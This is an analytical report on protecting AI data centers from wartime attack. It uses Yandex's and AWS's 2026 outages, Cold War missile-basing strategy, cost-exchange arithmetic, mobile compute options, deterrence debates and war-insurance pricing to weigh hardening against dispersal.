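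The company soon ran short of capacity. After the first two attacks it arranged for three competitors to take over affected customers more quickly, and on October 12 it was still limiting how much additional computing customers could use, according to The Insider. On November 2 President Putin ordered commercial data center operators to reserve 10% of their capacity for a list of essential services. The three damaged sites have a combined power capacity of about 115 megawatts, around 6% of the Russian market, according to figures in URBC's *«Могут быть проблемы на сервере»* (2026). A 10% reserve across the whole market would exceed the combined capacity of all three sites, but customers outside the list would get none of it.

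Services recovered at different speeds. Taxis, food delivery and scooter rental were working again by October 19, and the payment service Yandex Pay had its main functions back by the end of the month, according to Expert's *«Яндекс» заявил о невозможности восстановить часть данных в Yandex Cloud*. Payments took longer even though they were Yandex's top priority, perhaps because a payment system can't reopen until its records are reliable. During the outage, taxi drivers took orders by telephone and received addresses by text message. Yandex has since prepared three versions of its taxi service for different levels of lost capacity, the most basic of which does little more than find a driver and pass on the order.

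Yandex engineers opened a replacement zone for cloud customers in 13 days, work that normally takes months, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026), a summary of a broadcast in which Yandex managers described the recovery. That is fast for a new zone, but a long time for an online shop whose database is offline. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* reports that the zone's location is secret and that it initially offers fewer services than the others.

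### What Yandex's two recovery figures mean

On November 10 Yandex announced that it had recovered 97.16% of its cloud customers' data and that the other 2.84% was permanently lost. Stolyarov reports in *Russia's Yandex says nearly 3% of cloud customer data lost after attacks* that, according to the company, the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had no backups on the platform. By the end of November, users could again access 99.99% of the data on Disk, Yandex's service for storing consumers' photos and documents. At that point Yandex had not confirmed any case in which it had permanently lost every copy of a file.

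Disk did better because it kept copies of each file at different sites and could deliver the file as long as one copy was available. Full recovery still took several weeks. Engineers had to reassemble racks of drives and then repair fragments of damaged files, so much of the hardware must have been salvageable.

Yandex's cloud disks may have had no copy at a second site. Yandex Cloud's *Проблемы при работе с дисками 19 июня 2020 года* (2020) describes a system that kept the copies of each disk on servers in different racks of one zone and could lose two servers in a group without losing data. When three servers in the same group failed within 90 minutes, some customers lost data. Databases spread over several zones lost no data and only stopped accepting changes for a few minutes. If Yandex still stored cloud disks this way in 2026, a fire could have destroyed every copy.

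The 2.84% is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a share of. If it covers all data in Yandex's cloud, including data in buildings that no drone hit, the damaged sites lost a larger share of their own data. For example, if those sites held a third of all the data, they lost about 8.5% of what they held. According to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* (2026), Yandex has not disclosed how many customers lost data or how the losses were divided among the sites.

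Yandex reports that customers who used its backup tools lost nothing. That is good evidence that backups work, but the company has not said how old the restored copies were, so recent changes may still be missing.

Yandex now turns backup on by default for new virtual machines, though customers can switch it off. Owners of existing machines apparently still have to turn it on themselves. The company also advises customers to keep at least one copy somewhere separate.

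### Were the supercomputers damaged?

Yandex trained its AI models partly on three supercomputers, two in Sasovo and one in Vladimir. Early reports suggested that all three were out of action for a long time. *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (UA.News, 2026) relays an investigation by the news site T-invariant, which reported that soot entered the server racks through the outside-air cooling and caused widespread short circuits. Cleaning could take up to half a year, and replacing damaged GPUs could take years because of sanctions.

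Yandex later gave a very different account in a press release quoted in Kommersant's *«Яндекс»: суперкомпьютеры компании не получили повреждений при атаках на ЦОДы*. The company said that the machines were undamaged, that it had already moved them and that they would soon be running again. Yandex set no restart date, according to CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА* (2026).

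The mechanism in the soot report is plausible, because Yandex cools its data centers with outside air and no additional chilling, as CNews reported in June, and there was a fire at Sasovo. But neither fact establishes that soot reached the supercomputers. Both accounts could be partly true if soot damaged ordinary servers in other halls, or if Yandex counts a machine that only needed cleaning as undamaged.

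For now, Yandex's claim that its machines survived is more credible than a second-hand report from before the announcement, because the company knows their condition better than anyone. But it also has a strong interest in reassuring customers and investors, and its promise of a quick return is unproven. A dated restart, or a new model trained on the relocated machines, would be much better evidence than either account.

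### The recoveries compared

| | AWS in the UAE | AWS in Bahrain | Yandex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zones or sites lost | Two of three zones at once | One zone in March, another in April | Two sites completely and one partly, October 8–11 |
| Data lost for good | Whatever was only in mec1-az2 | Whatever was only in the region | 2.84% of cloud customers' data |
| Time to service elsewhere | Days for the best prepared | Weeks for most customers, before the region went offline | 13 days to open a replacement zone, about three weeks for payments |
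| Service at the original sites | Still impaired in mid-September | None in mid-September | No restoration date announced |
| Replacement equipment | In progress, no completion date | Next update due in early 2027 | Up to six months for delivery |

The delivery estimate for Yandex comes from an unnamed industry source quoted in Kommersant. The Insider also cites market participants who thought it nearly impossible to get large numbers of servers before the end of 2026. AWS can buy equipment much more easily, yet it restored its sites no faster. Installing new servers in a building that may be attacked again is a poor investment. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, cruise missiles hit the Bahrain data center months after the first strikes.

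AWS and Yandex supplied most of these figures, and both want to keep their customers. Their reports of permanent losses are the most believable, because neither company had any reason to exaggerate them.

### Moving a frontier cluster

Neither operator has reported how a large training run fared in the attacks. The recovery of ordinary cloud data is only a partial guide, because a training run needs its whole checkpoint, while someone who recovers 97% of their photos has most of what they wanted. Suppose the only copy of a checkpoint is spread over 100 drives, and each drive has an independent 2.84% chance of being lost. All 100 would survive only 5.6% of the time (0.9716 to the power of 100). Losing the checkpoint 60 days into a run on a campus like Abilene would waste about $1 billion worth of computing.

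Yandex's relocation would also be difficult to repeat at a larger scale. According to Yandex's *Supercomputers*, Chervonenkis, the most powerful of the three machines, has 1,592 GPUs in 199 servers. A cluster of 100,000 current Nvidia GPUs would fill about 1,400 racks. At 120 kilowatts each, the racks would need 167 megawatts, more than Yandex's three damaged sites have combined. The new halls would also need liquid cooling.

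If such a cluster survived an attack, moving it would probably still be quicker than building a new campus, which takes two years. But the operator is unlikely to find enough unused power and cooling afterwards, so it would need to reserve space beforehand or plan to displace other work.

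## Is it better to harden one site, spread out or keep moving?

Spreading out is usually the best choice for a large AI operator, provided the sites don't all depend on the same substation or supplier. Hardening makes sense for small, vital parts of a campus, such as its transformers or a storage vault. No existing technology can keep a gigawatt of computing moving. Military planners weighed the same three options during the Cold War to protect nuclear weapons from a surprise attack.

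### How nuclear planners protected their missiles

The planners wanted to deter an attack by making sure that enough weapons would survive it. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* lists four ways to protect such a force: mobility, hardening, concealment and dispersal. Some commentators in the 1950s thought that even ten old bombers would deter an enemy with 10,000 missiles. Wohlstetter (1958) replied in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that each bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving, even in a strong shelter at its own base. He concluded that no single measure would be enough.

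Hardening meant putting missiles in silos, which are concrete tubes in the ground with heavy lids. Silos quickly become less protective as attacking missiles get more accurate, because under the blast-scaling rule, halving a warhead's miss distance has the same effect as making its explosion eight times as large. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimate in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that a US land-based missile had a 54% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and a 74% chance in 2017. For submarine-launched missiles, the chance rose from 9% to 80%.

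In the late 1970s, the US Air Force planned to hide 200 new MX missiles among 4,600 shelters, so that the Soviet Union would have to attack every shelter. If 3,000 warheads each destroyed one shelter, about 70 missiles would survive. The plan would work only if the locations stayed secret and the Soviets didn't build many more warheads. OTA's *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study for Congress, estimated that if Soviet forces kept growing, the United States would need 350 missiles and 8,250 shelters by 1990. Construction would take so long that the Air Force would have to choose the number of shelters before it knew how many warheads the Soviets were building. GAO's *The MX Weapon System* warned that, without a treaty, the Soviets could build enough weapons to neutralize the system.

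Mobile launchers had other drawbacks. OTA considered small submarines highly survivable but did not expect them to be available before 1990. Keeping the missiles constantly airborne on aircraft would cost $80–100 billion over ten years, at 1980 prices. Trucks were not feasible because each missile weighed about 87 tonnes.

President Reagan rejected the shelters in 1981. Congress later limited the force to 50 missiles in existing silos, whose vulnerability had prompted the search for a new base.

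### Why a campus is harder to protect than a missile

A gigawatt campus is much harder to hide than a missile in a shelter, which uses little power and gives few signs of its presence. The campus gives off a gigawatt of heat, and its chillers are visible in commercial satellite images. Empty halls would make poor decoys because anyone with a thermal camera could see which halls were working. Lieber and Press argue that better sensors are making even mobile missile launchers easier to find, and a campus that can't move is a much easier target.

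Data centers cannot leave when a threat appears, as aircraft can. The Council on Foreign Relations article contrasts data centers with the B-1 bombers that the United States moved out of the United Kingdom in October 2026. A data center also has to work every day, using outside power, water and network connections, while a missile only has to survive until launch.

In other ways the operator is better off than the nuclear planner. Attackers have so far used drones and conventional missiles against data centers, and these weapons damage parts of a site rather than destroying all of it. Delays are also less serious for the operator. OTA found that missiles buried very deep might take several days to launch after an order, a major drawback for a weapon, but a training run with a safe checkpoint can wait that long.

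### The cost of making an attacker strike five times

The cost-exchange ratio is what the attacker must spend to undo a protective measure, divided by what the defender spent on it. A ratio above 1 favors the defender. In Wohlstetter's comparison for bomber bases, each additional base cost the defender far more than one extra weapon cost the attacker.

Suppose an operator splits 5 GW of computing into five sites of 1 GW. Each extra site needs its own perimeter, grid connection, staff and spare parts, which might add $300 million over five years. Four extra sites then cost $1.2 billion, or 0.75% of the $160 billion that five campuses like Abilene would cost. Suppose also that 50 drones at $50,000 each can stop one site by destroying its shared power or cooling equipment. Stopping everything now takes four more strikes, which cost the attacker $10 million:

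$10 million ÷ $1,200 million = 0.008

The attacker can therefore undo each dollar of protection for less than a cent. The other rows of this table also use round assumed prices, except that the hardening row takes the earlier estimate of $5 billion per gigawatt:

| Measure | Defender's extra cost | Attacker's extra cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split 5 GW into five sites | $1.2 billion | $10 million for four more strikes | 0.008 |
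| Harden a 5 GW campus above ground | $25 billion | $27.5 million to send 20 missiles instead of 50 drones | 0.001 |
| Shoot down a drone with a large air-defense missile | $4 million | $50,000 for another drone | 0.01 |
| Shoot down a drone with two small interceptor drones | $10,000 | $50,000 for another drone | 5 |

Results like these helped to change US nuclear policy. Kent writes in *Thinking About America's Defense* that a study he led found the Soviet Union could overwhelm any US investment in limiting damage by spending less on a larger attack. The United States then put more emphasis on being able to strike back. For an AI operator, the equivalent is being able to resume work elsewhere.

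But the ratio leaves out the damage that each strike does. If one strike stops a single 5 GW campus, the operator wastes $87.5 million a day, at the Abilene rate. If it stops one site of five, the operator wastes $17.5 million. The difference is $70 million a day, so splitting the campus pays for itself if it prevents 17 days of such an outage. (The gain would be smaller if the large campus had several separate substations, as a well-designed one would.)

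A low ratio matters most when the attacker can easily launch more strikes. Ukraine hit three Yandex sites in just four days. But many attackers have a limited stock of weapons or fear retaliation if they continue. Wohlstetter also argued that dispersal forces the attacker to mount a larger raid, which is harder to coordinate and easier to detect in time.

Experts disagree about whether dispersal is enough. An insurance executive quoted in CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) thinks operators can do little to harden data centers against bombs and drones, so they have to rely on redundancy. In *Nowhere Is Safe*, Blank argues for going underground. He points out that the US Air Force scattered its aircraft among remote bases instead of building shelters, and that cheap drones found them anyway. He proposes tunnels 15 to 30 feet down. These would suit aircraft,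 command posts or a small vault, but a gigawatt data center would still need coolers on the surface.

### When one event stops all five sites

Suppose that during a war each site has a 5% chance of being out of service at any given time. With one site, the operator's chance of having no capacity is also 5%. With five sites that fail independently, it is about 0.00003%. But if 5% of each site's risk comes from a shared cause that disables all five at once, the chance rises to 0.25%, and if half of each site's risk is shared, it rises to 2.5%.

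The average loss is 5% of capacity in every case. With five independent sites, the operator trades a small chance of losing everything for a 23% chance that at least one site is down. This is better for a service that needs to stay online, because the remaining sites can keep serving most users. But a synchronous training run that needs all five sites would stop more often than a run at a single site.

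Shared risks are easy to overlook. Sites in different towns may all draw power from one transmission substation, burn gas from one pipeline, or use the same software and passwords. In Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026), the UAE government's head of cybersecurity calls for protection to cover substations, cable routes, subsea links and every vendor with remote access.

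Relying on the same supplier is also a shared risk, though a slower one. Almost all of the UAE's access to advanced chips depends on Nvidia, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). Two of the country's main AI companies, G42 and Core42, can buy the chips without a US export license until April 6, 2027. After that, they will have to apply for one unless they have become US companies or the US government changes the rule. Losing access wouldn't switch off any working GPUs, but after an attack it could delay replacements at every site, however far apart the sites are.

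### The UAE's plan to spread out

The best-known attempt to apply these ideas is in the UAE, where G42 is leading construction of a 5 GW, 26-square-kilometer campus in Abu Dhabi. In September 2026, Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reported that the authorities were revising the plan. Four of its six sources expected the project to become a network of data centers across the country.

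The first phase, a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE, would stay where it is, with some changes to protect it from air attack. It is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and was attacked during the war. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed its supposed location on a map.

The parts of the redesign are not equally certain:

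| Change | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sites across the country after the first phase | Likely, according to four sources |
| Interceptors and jamming equipment | Already going into the redesign, according to three sources |
| Blast-resistant concrete, extra backup power and cooling | Likely, according to one source |
| Some underground buildings | Under consideration |
| Sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data | Under consideration, according to two sources |

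G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the project's details were under continuous review for security and resilience. This doesn't contradict the sources, since a company can keep building the first phase while it redesigns the rest. Reuters could not determine how close the new plan was to completion, or how it would affect costs and the schedule.

News reports since then have settled little, because the government has not published a revised plan. In late October, EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) still described the new plan as unfinished. G42's data center division expected to deliver the first 200 megawatts before the end of the year. G42 and the Saudi company Humain had both announced plans to harden their infrastructure, without giving details. Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces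 its biggest test yet* (2026) describes the redesign with more certainty than Reuters did, while EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still refers to a single 5 GW campus.

If the first phase stays where it is and the rest moves, a strike on Stargate UAE could stop up to 20% of the planned capacity instead of all of it. Spreading out suits this project because it is meant to serve government agencies and businesses, and serving models is much easier to spread across sites than training them.

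The UAE is only about 500 kilometers across at its widest, so Iranian drones can reach any site in it, which limits the benefit of spreading out there. Similar distances did not protect Yandex's sites. The UAE's mountains are mostly in the north and east, which are among the parts nearest to Iran. For an operator that wants to keep working through a war, a site on another continent would add more protection than a sixth site in the UAE.

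### Jammers, interceptors and who may use them

Active defense means stopping a weapon before it arrives. Radar, cameras and microphones detect a drone, and then a jammer blocks its radio link or satellite navigation, or an interceptor destroys it. Jamming is cheap, but it fails against drones that navigate by onboard camera or receive commands through a trailing optical fiber. Interceptors for cruise and ballistic missiles are far more expensive, and air forces own nearly all of them.

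The MX planners found an efficient way to use a small number of interceptors. OTA explains that a defense unit could hide near each missile and shoot down the first warhead aimed at it. The Soviets wouldn't know which shelters had this protection, so they would have to send two warheads to every shelter. Adding 200 defense units would therefore have the same effect as doubling the number of shelters from 4,600 to 9,200.

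A data center operator can't use this trick, because everyone knows where the halls are. Spreading out also makes active defense harder. Suppose the operator has 200 interceptors, each of which can stop one drone. At one campus, they could stop all the drones in a 100-drone attack. If they were split evenly among five sites, each site would have 40, and an attacker who sent all 100 drones to one site would get 60 through. Each site also needs its own radars and crews, and the good cost-exchange ratio of small interceptors doesn't include the cost of keeping these ready every night.

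US law limits what a private operator can do about drones. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so a company that shoots one down may be committing a crime. It also bans private jamming, which can disrupt emergency calls and aircraft navigation. Congress has given some federal agencies the power to stop drones, and extended it to trained state and local police in December 2025, but not to data center companies. A company can still buy sensors, install nets and arrange for the authorities to respond, though the drones may arrive before the authorities do.

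In a war, the state has to provide the defense. Company employees who fire at enemy aircraft could lose their legal protection as civilians. An air-defense battery is a lawful military target, so placing one beside a data center may draw fire toward the data center. Some data centers may already be lawful targets because they handle both military and civilian data. According to CNN, Iran justified its July attack on Amazon's Bahrain site by citing the company's work for US military intelligence.

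### What can move, and what it can run

Mobile data centers are much smaller than a campus. The US company Armada builds modules that can go wherever there is electricity. According to ServerNews, its largest, Orion, has a capacity of 10 MW, and the next largest, Leviathan, 1.77 MW.

An Orion could hold about 70 current Nvidia racks, or 5,000 GPUs, after allowing for cooling. Each rack has about 13 TB of GPU memory, enough to run a model with a trillion weights, which takes up 2 TB. One Orion could therefore serve a frontier model to a government or a large company, and it could easily store several 14 TB checkpoints. But a training run that takes a gigawatt campus 100 days would take one Orion about 27 years. A hundred Orions could match the campus, but they would need a gigawatt of power and fast links, which would make them very hard to move.

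Armada and Traysar, a company that develops underground structures for the US military, plan to study burying Armada's modules, but they have not announced a working installation. Traysar has a truck-mounted drilling platform called Terminus. The companies want to connect buried modules into a network so that critical work never depends on one site. Removing the heat from a 10 MW module is manageable because it takes about 0.24 cubic meters of water a second, which fits through a pipe 32 centimeters wide in each direction. The module would still need a cooler and a power supply on the surface, and it would no longer be mobile once buried.

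Ships can carry more. A data center on a barge in Stockton, California, has a capacity of about 7 MW, and in 2025 the Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines announced plans to convert a ship into a data center of up to 73 MW. Fourteen such ships would have about the capacity of a campus. In port, a ship can use fiber and grid power but is as easy to find as a building. At sea, it has to generate its own electricity and communicate by satellite. With the terminal assumed earlier, it could send text to about 800 users at once. A ship could be useful for carrying an encrypted checkpoint out of a war zone.

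Computers in orbit are much further from useful scale. In November 2025 the startup Starcloud launched a satellite with one Nvidia H100 GPU, which draws up to 700 watts, and used it to train a very small language model. The solar arrays of the International Space Station produce around 100 kilowatts, less than one current Nvidia rack needs. Cooling is also difficult because a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. A panel at 45 °C radiates about 1,000 watts per square meter, counting both sides, so radiating a gigawatt would take about a square kilometer of panels. Satellites also follow predictable orbits, so a state with anti-satellite weapons would know where to aim.

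| Platform | Capacity | Number for 1 GW | Serve users | Hold backups | Train a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armada Leviathan | 1.77 MW | 565 | Yes, a small group | Yes | No |
| Armada Orion | 10 MW | 100 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Buried module | Up to 10 MW, if it works as planned | 100 | Yes | Yes, the best use | No |
| Planned data center ship | 73 MW | 14 | In port | Yes | Only as part of a fleet in port |
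| Satellite with one GPU | 0.7 kW | 1.4 million | Hardly | Possibly | No |

### Would better protection make war more likely?

Protecting AI data centers could also affect whether countries attack them. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the ability to sabotage AI projects can keep the peace. They expect a state close to building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly all tasks, to frighten its rivals. The rivals could respond with cyberattacks on its training runs or, if those failed, with strikes on its data centers. They argue that this threat deters each state from trying to race ahead alone, and they call the result mutual assured AI malfunction.

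This form of deterrence works only if the projects remain vulnerable. If a state moved its main cluster under a mountain and spread the rest of its compute over ten secret sites, its rivals might no longer be able to stop it. They would therefore have a reason to strike before the tunnels were finished.

Critics answer that states can harden and disperse their computing, so deterrence can't depend on their choosing not to. Sabotage may also delay a training run only briefly. In the earlier example, losing one of five sites added 15 days to a run with 60 days left. An attacker that wanted to stop the run for good would have to keep striking, and each strike would bring the two countries closer to war.

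Critics also argue that vulnerability invites attack, which was the standard view among nuclear strategists. RAND's *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* warns that bombers exposed on the ground would make both sides "trigger happy", because whoever struck first could disarm the other. If the bombers were protected, neither side would gain much by rushing to attack.

Whether that lesson applies to data centers depends on whether they are more like weapons or cities. Cold War deterrence relied on protecting weapons but leaving cities exposed, so that each side had something to lose. If a frontier cluster is like a bomber, which its owner could use to win a war, leaving it exposed tempts a rival to strike first. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats an exposed cluster more like a city, held hostage for its owner's good behavior. A cluster could be both at once, so the nuclear analogy can't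 settle whether to protect it.

The attacks of 2026 support the critics on only part of the question. Neither the Gulf states nor Russia was about to build a superintelligence, and their enemies hit the data centers for ordinary military and economic reasons. Exposed data centers are therefore at risk of attack even when nobody is racing to build one. But the attacks reveal little about how the United States or China would react if the other seemed close to a decisive lead.

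Most of the protections operators are considering would not change that balance much. Nets, spare transformers and remote checkpoints help against drones and accidents, but the United States or China could still stop a cluster with missiles or cyberattacks. Deep, secret sites could change the balance more by putting a project beyond a rival's reach. A government worried about a first strike should therefore be more willing to tell its rivals where such a site is and what it is for.

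## How much protection is worth paying for?

A protective measure is worth buying if it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs. On a $30 billion campus, a $1.5 billion measure has to cut the chance of total loss over the campus's life by about five percentage points to break even. Few measures at that price would pay off in a peaceful region, where the entire risk is probably below five percent, but some would pay off near a war.

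### What a gigawatt campus costs

The investment firm Bernstein put the cost of a gigawatt campus at about $35 billion in late 2025, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). In this breakdown, the two approximate shares are what remains after subtracting Bernstein's other figures:

| Part | Share | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 39% | $13.7 billion |
| Networking | 13% | $4.6 billion |
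| Other computer parts | about 6% | $2 billion |
| Generators and turbines | 6% | $2.1 billion |
| Transformers | 5% | $1.8 billion |
| UPS | 4% | $1.4 billion |
| Cooling | 4% | $1.4 billion |
| Building, wiring and everything else | about 23% | $8 billion |

Newer chips cost more. Foxconn, which assembles servers for Nvidia, expects a gigawatt with Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks to cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The 3,557 racks, at $9.1 million each, account for 69% of that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives nearly the same split, with $30 billion for computers and $14 billion for the rest. Epoch's figures are for each gigawatt the servers use, and the total is closer to $30 billion for each gigawatt the whole site uses, including cooling.

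The servers also lose value much faster than the buildings. Each generation of chips does more work with the same electricity, so a site with limited power earns less by keeping old ones. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* puts the yearly cost of financing and lost value at 24 cents per dollar spent on servers and 13 cents per dollar spent on the facility. With $30 billion spent on servers and $14 billion on the facility, servers make up 80% of the yearly capital cost. The model's total cost, including electricity and staff, is about $8.5 billion a year for a gigawatt of servers. It rises to $13 billion if the servers last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven.

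### The break-even rule

Let p₀ be the chance of losing the campus without the measure, p₁ the chance with it, L the loss and C the cost of the measure. The measure pays for itself if:

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

If the loss (L) is $30 billion and the protection costs (C) $1.5 billion, the protection is worth buying only if it lowers the chance of the loss by more than 1.5 ÷ 30, or five percentage points. Cutting the chance from 8% to 3% just breaks even. If the chance starts at 4%, even a measure that eliminates it costs more than it saves.

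Preventing smaller losses also has value. The campus's cost, spread over five years, is $16.4 million a day, so a 60-day outage wastes about $1 billion. If the measure also reduces the chance of such an outage by 20 percentage points, it saves an expected $200 million, and the chance of total loss needs to fall by only 4.3 points to justify the measure.

An encrypted offsite copy is far easier to justify. Suppose the link, storage, key custodians and restore drills cost $2 million a year, or $10 million over five years. If the copy protects a training run that has already used $1 billion of computing, it pays for itself by making the loss of that run one percentage point less likely. It also protects against accidental deletion and ordinary fires, but not against the loss of computing capacity.

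### Aging chips and long waits

The $30 billion figure overstates what a later attack would destroy. Suppose $20 billion went on computers that lose value evenly over five years, and $10 billion on buildings and equipment that lose value evenly over 15. The campus would be worth $16 billion after three years, and its average value over the first five years would be about $18 billion.

Waiting for replacements raises the loss further. The operator no longer pays for the destroyed campus, so during the wait it loses the value of the computing minus its cost. If the computing cost $6 billion a year and was worth twice that, each year of waiting adds $6 billion to the loss.

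| What the loss includes | Loss | Fall in chance needed for a $1.5 billion measure |
|---|---|---|
| Full purchase price | $30 billion | 5 points |
| Average remaining value | $18 billion | 8.2 points |
| Average value and a one-year wait | $24 billion | 6.2 points |
| Average value and a two-year wait | $30 billion | 5 points |
| The same, with computing worth three times its cost | $42 billion | 3.5 points |

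Protection can also cause delays. If the extra construction makes the campus open three months late, after the chips have been paid for, $1.5 billion of equipment time is wasted. The measure then costs $3 billion in total, and the threshold rises from five points to ten. An operator that can postpone its chip deliveries loses less.

### Why outage records are no guide to attacks

Almost all recorded outages were accidents. *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped* (Rosanes, 2026) describes the March 2026 strikes on Amazon as the first known deliberate wartime attack on commercial data centers, so insurers had no history of such losses to work from.

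Even for accidents, the number of outages is a poor guide to their cost. Swiss Re's *Insuring AI* (2026) cites a 15-year study by the insurer FM, in which fires were 10.9% of loss events but 42.3% of the cost.

A worldwide average doesn't help either. S&P Global Ratings' *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks* counts roughly 11,000 data centers in operation. Drones attacked at least eight, or about 0.07%, in 2026: three in the Gulf in March and five in Russia in October. But the risk was far higher near either war and close to zero in Iowa.

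Weather records are more useful because weather, unlike an attacker, doesn't adapt to defenses. Swiss Re used 64 years of records to estimate that over a quarter of US data center capacity may be in places with at least three large-hail days a year.

### What war cover costs

Standard property, cyber and business-interruption policies usually exclude war, according to Hindustan Times' *Insurance That Covered Terror, Not War, Leaves Companies Rushing for Cover*. Terrorism insurance doesn't cover war damage either. A luxury hotel in Dubai that caught fire early in the war reportedly had cover for terrorism and sabotage, but not the separate political-violence policy that pays for war damage.

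The annual premium for $100 million of war and terrorism cover in the Gulf rose from $250,000 before the war to $5 million by April 2026 (Hoffman, 2026, *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*). Developers had been able to buy up to $3 billion of cover for one data center, but the insurance broker Aon thought it could then arrange about $100 million at most, or about 0.3% of the price of a $30 billion campus.

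Russian prices for terrorism and sabotage cover rose later. Kommersant's *ЦОД под щитом* gives a yearly rate of 0.03–0.06% of the insured sum in the first half of 2026, and 1–5% from October 1.

These prices are a rough guide to the risk, because insurers have to charge more than they expect to pay out. If claims use up half of the premiums, the prices imply:

| Market | Yearly price | Expected damage to a $30 billion campus over five years | Share a $1.5 billion measure must prevent |
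|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf before the war | 0.25% | $190 million | Can't pay off |
| Gulf, April 2026 | 5% | $3.8 billion | 40% |
| Russia, early 2026 | 0.03–0.06% | $23–45 million | Can't pay off |
| Russia since October 2026 | 1–5% | $0.75–3.8 billion | 40% at the highest price, can't pay off at the lowest |

The table assumes that each price lasts five years, but wartime prices probably won't last that long. The prices also include a charge for scarce insurance capital. And insurers can be badly wrong, since the Russian market was charging almost nothing a few months before the October strikes.

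### Deciding without a reliable probability

An operator can start from the break-even threshold and ask whether the plausible risk is above or below it. It helps to split the risk into questions that people can argue about separately. These percentages are only for illustration:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| War reaches the region during the campus's life | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| The enemy then attacks the site | 10% | 30% | 60% |
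| The attack destroys it | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Chance of total loss | 0.04% | 1.5% | 17% |

A $1.5 billion measure that halves the chance of destruction cuts the total by 0.02, 0.75 or 8.4 points, depending on the case. It passes the five-point test only in the high case, so the operator should buy it only if it expects something close to that case. The operator should buy a measure that passes in all three cases without waiting for a better forecast.

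When the right amount of protection depends on how the threat develops, the operator can pay for the option to decide later. Stronger foundations and some spare land might cost $100 million now and let the operator add walls and a second roof if the threat grows. This works only if builders can add them faster than the threat grows. Gulf insurance prices rose twentyfold in about a month, which is far too little time to add a roof.

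The break-even rule also treats a $30 billion loss as 20 times as bad as a $1.5 billion one. That is reasonable for a company with ten campuses, but a company with one campus and large debts might go bankrupt from the larger loss, so it has good reason to pay more than the break-even amount for protection.

### Who bears the loss

The operator bears most of the loss, even when the cause is an accident. S&P Global Ratings expects insurable values of $20–30 billion per site, while Insurance Insider's *Data centre dispatches* describes limits of $2.7 billion from one provider and up to $5 billion from FM. An S&P analyst quoted in Urosevic's *Data centre boom leaves hyperscalers self insuring billions, S&P says* thinks insurance covers a third of a large campus, or half at best. Much of the rest goes to captives, which are insurance companies the operators own, so the operators still bear those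 losses.

When an AI company rents its data center, the landlord usually insures the building and the tenant insures the equipment, according to Mondaq's *Beyond Bricks And Mortar*. The landlord decides how strong the building is, but the tenant owns most of the value inside it. A tenant who wants better protection has to negotiate for it before construction and will probably have to pay for it.

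Cloud customers get little compensation for outages. The Gulf strikes cost Amazon about $150 million in customer credits, according to a Forbes report relayed in Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers*. Credits reduce a customer's cloud bill but don't pay for lost sales or data. Customers may also struggle to insure themselves, because most business-interruption policies pay only after physical damage. The Business Times' *US$7 trillion data-centre boom is creating gaps in insurance cover in Apac* quotes a broker who had searched for 18 months and found only three insurers close to a solution for outages. Regulators haven't settled who should pay when a facility goes offline, according to Wood's *The data center risk that rarely triggers a damage-based policy* (2026).

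If the damage is at a supplier, such as a power plant, a claim may depend on how the policy defines the property the customer relies on. McGuireWoods' *When Geopolitics Disrupts the Cloud* (2026) also predicts that some insurers will refuse claims for cyberattacks they attribute to a state, even without proof of the state's involvement.

The Insider's *Страховка российских дата-центров от дронов подорожала более чем в 100 раз* reports that the Russian central bank's reinsurance company now covers practically all of the country's terrorism and sabotage risk. Under its standard terms for data centers, the owner pays for the first 50 million roubles of damage and the payout is capped at 10 billion. In September 2026 the central bank announced 165 billion roubles of new capital for the company. A state can therefore keep this insurance available during a war, but at a high price and with strict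 limits.

### What the law requires

US law doesn't require a private AI data center to survive an attack. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that owners largely set their own security requirements and that the Trump administration had not signaled any new ones. The government classifies information technology as a critical-infrastructure sector, but this mainly means that it offers advice and shares information. Binding duties come through contracts. For example, cloud services that federal agencies use have to meet FedRAMP's recovery requirements.

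The government's 2025 AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers, aimed at military and intelligence work, but it doesn't bind private operators. The defense policy act for 2026 goes further. It requires the Pentagon to develop physical and cyber security requirements for the AI it buys, and these can become binding on its contractors.

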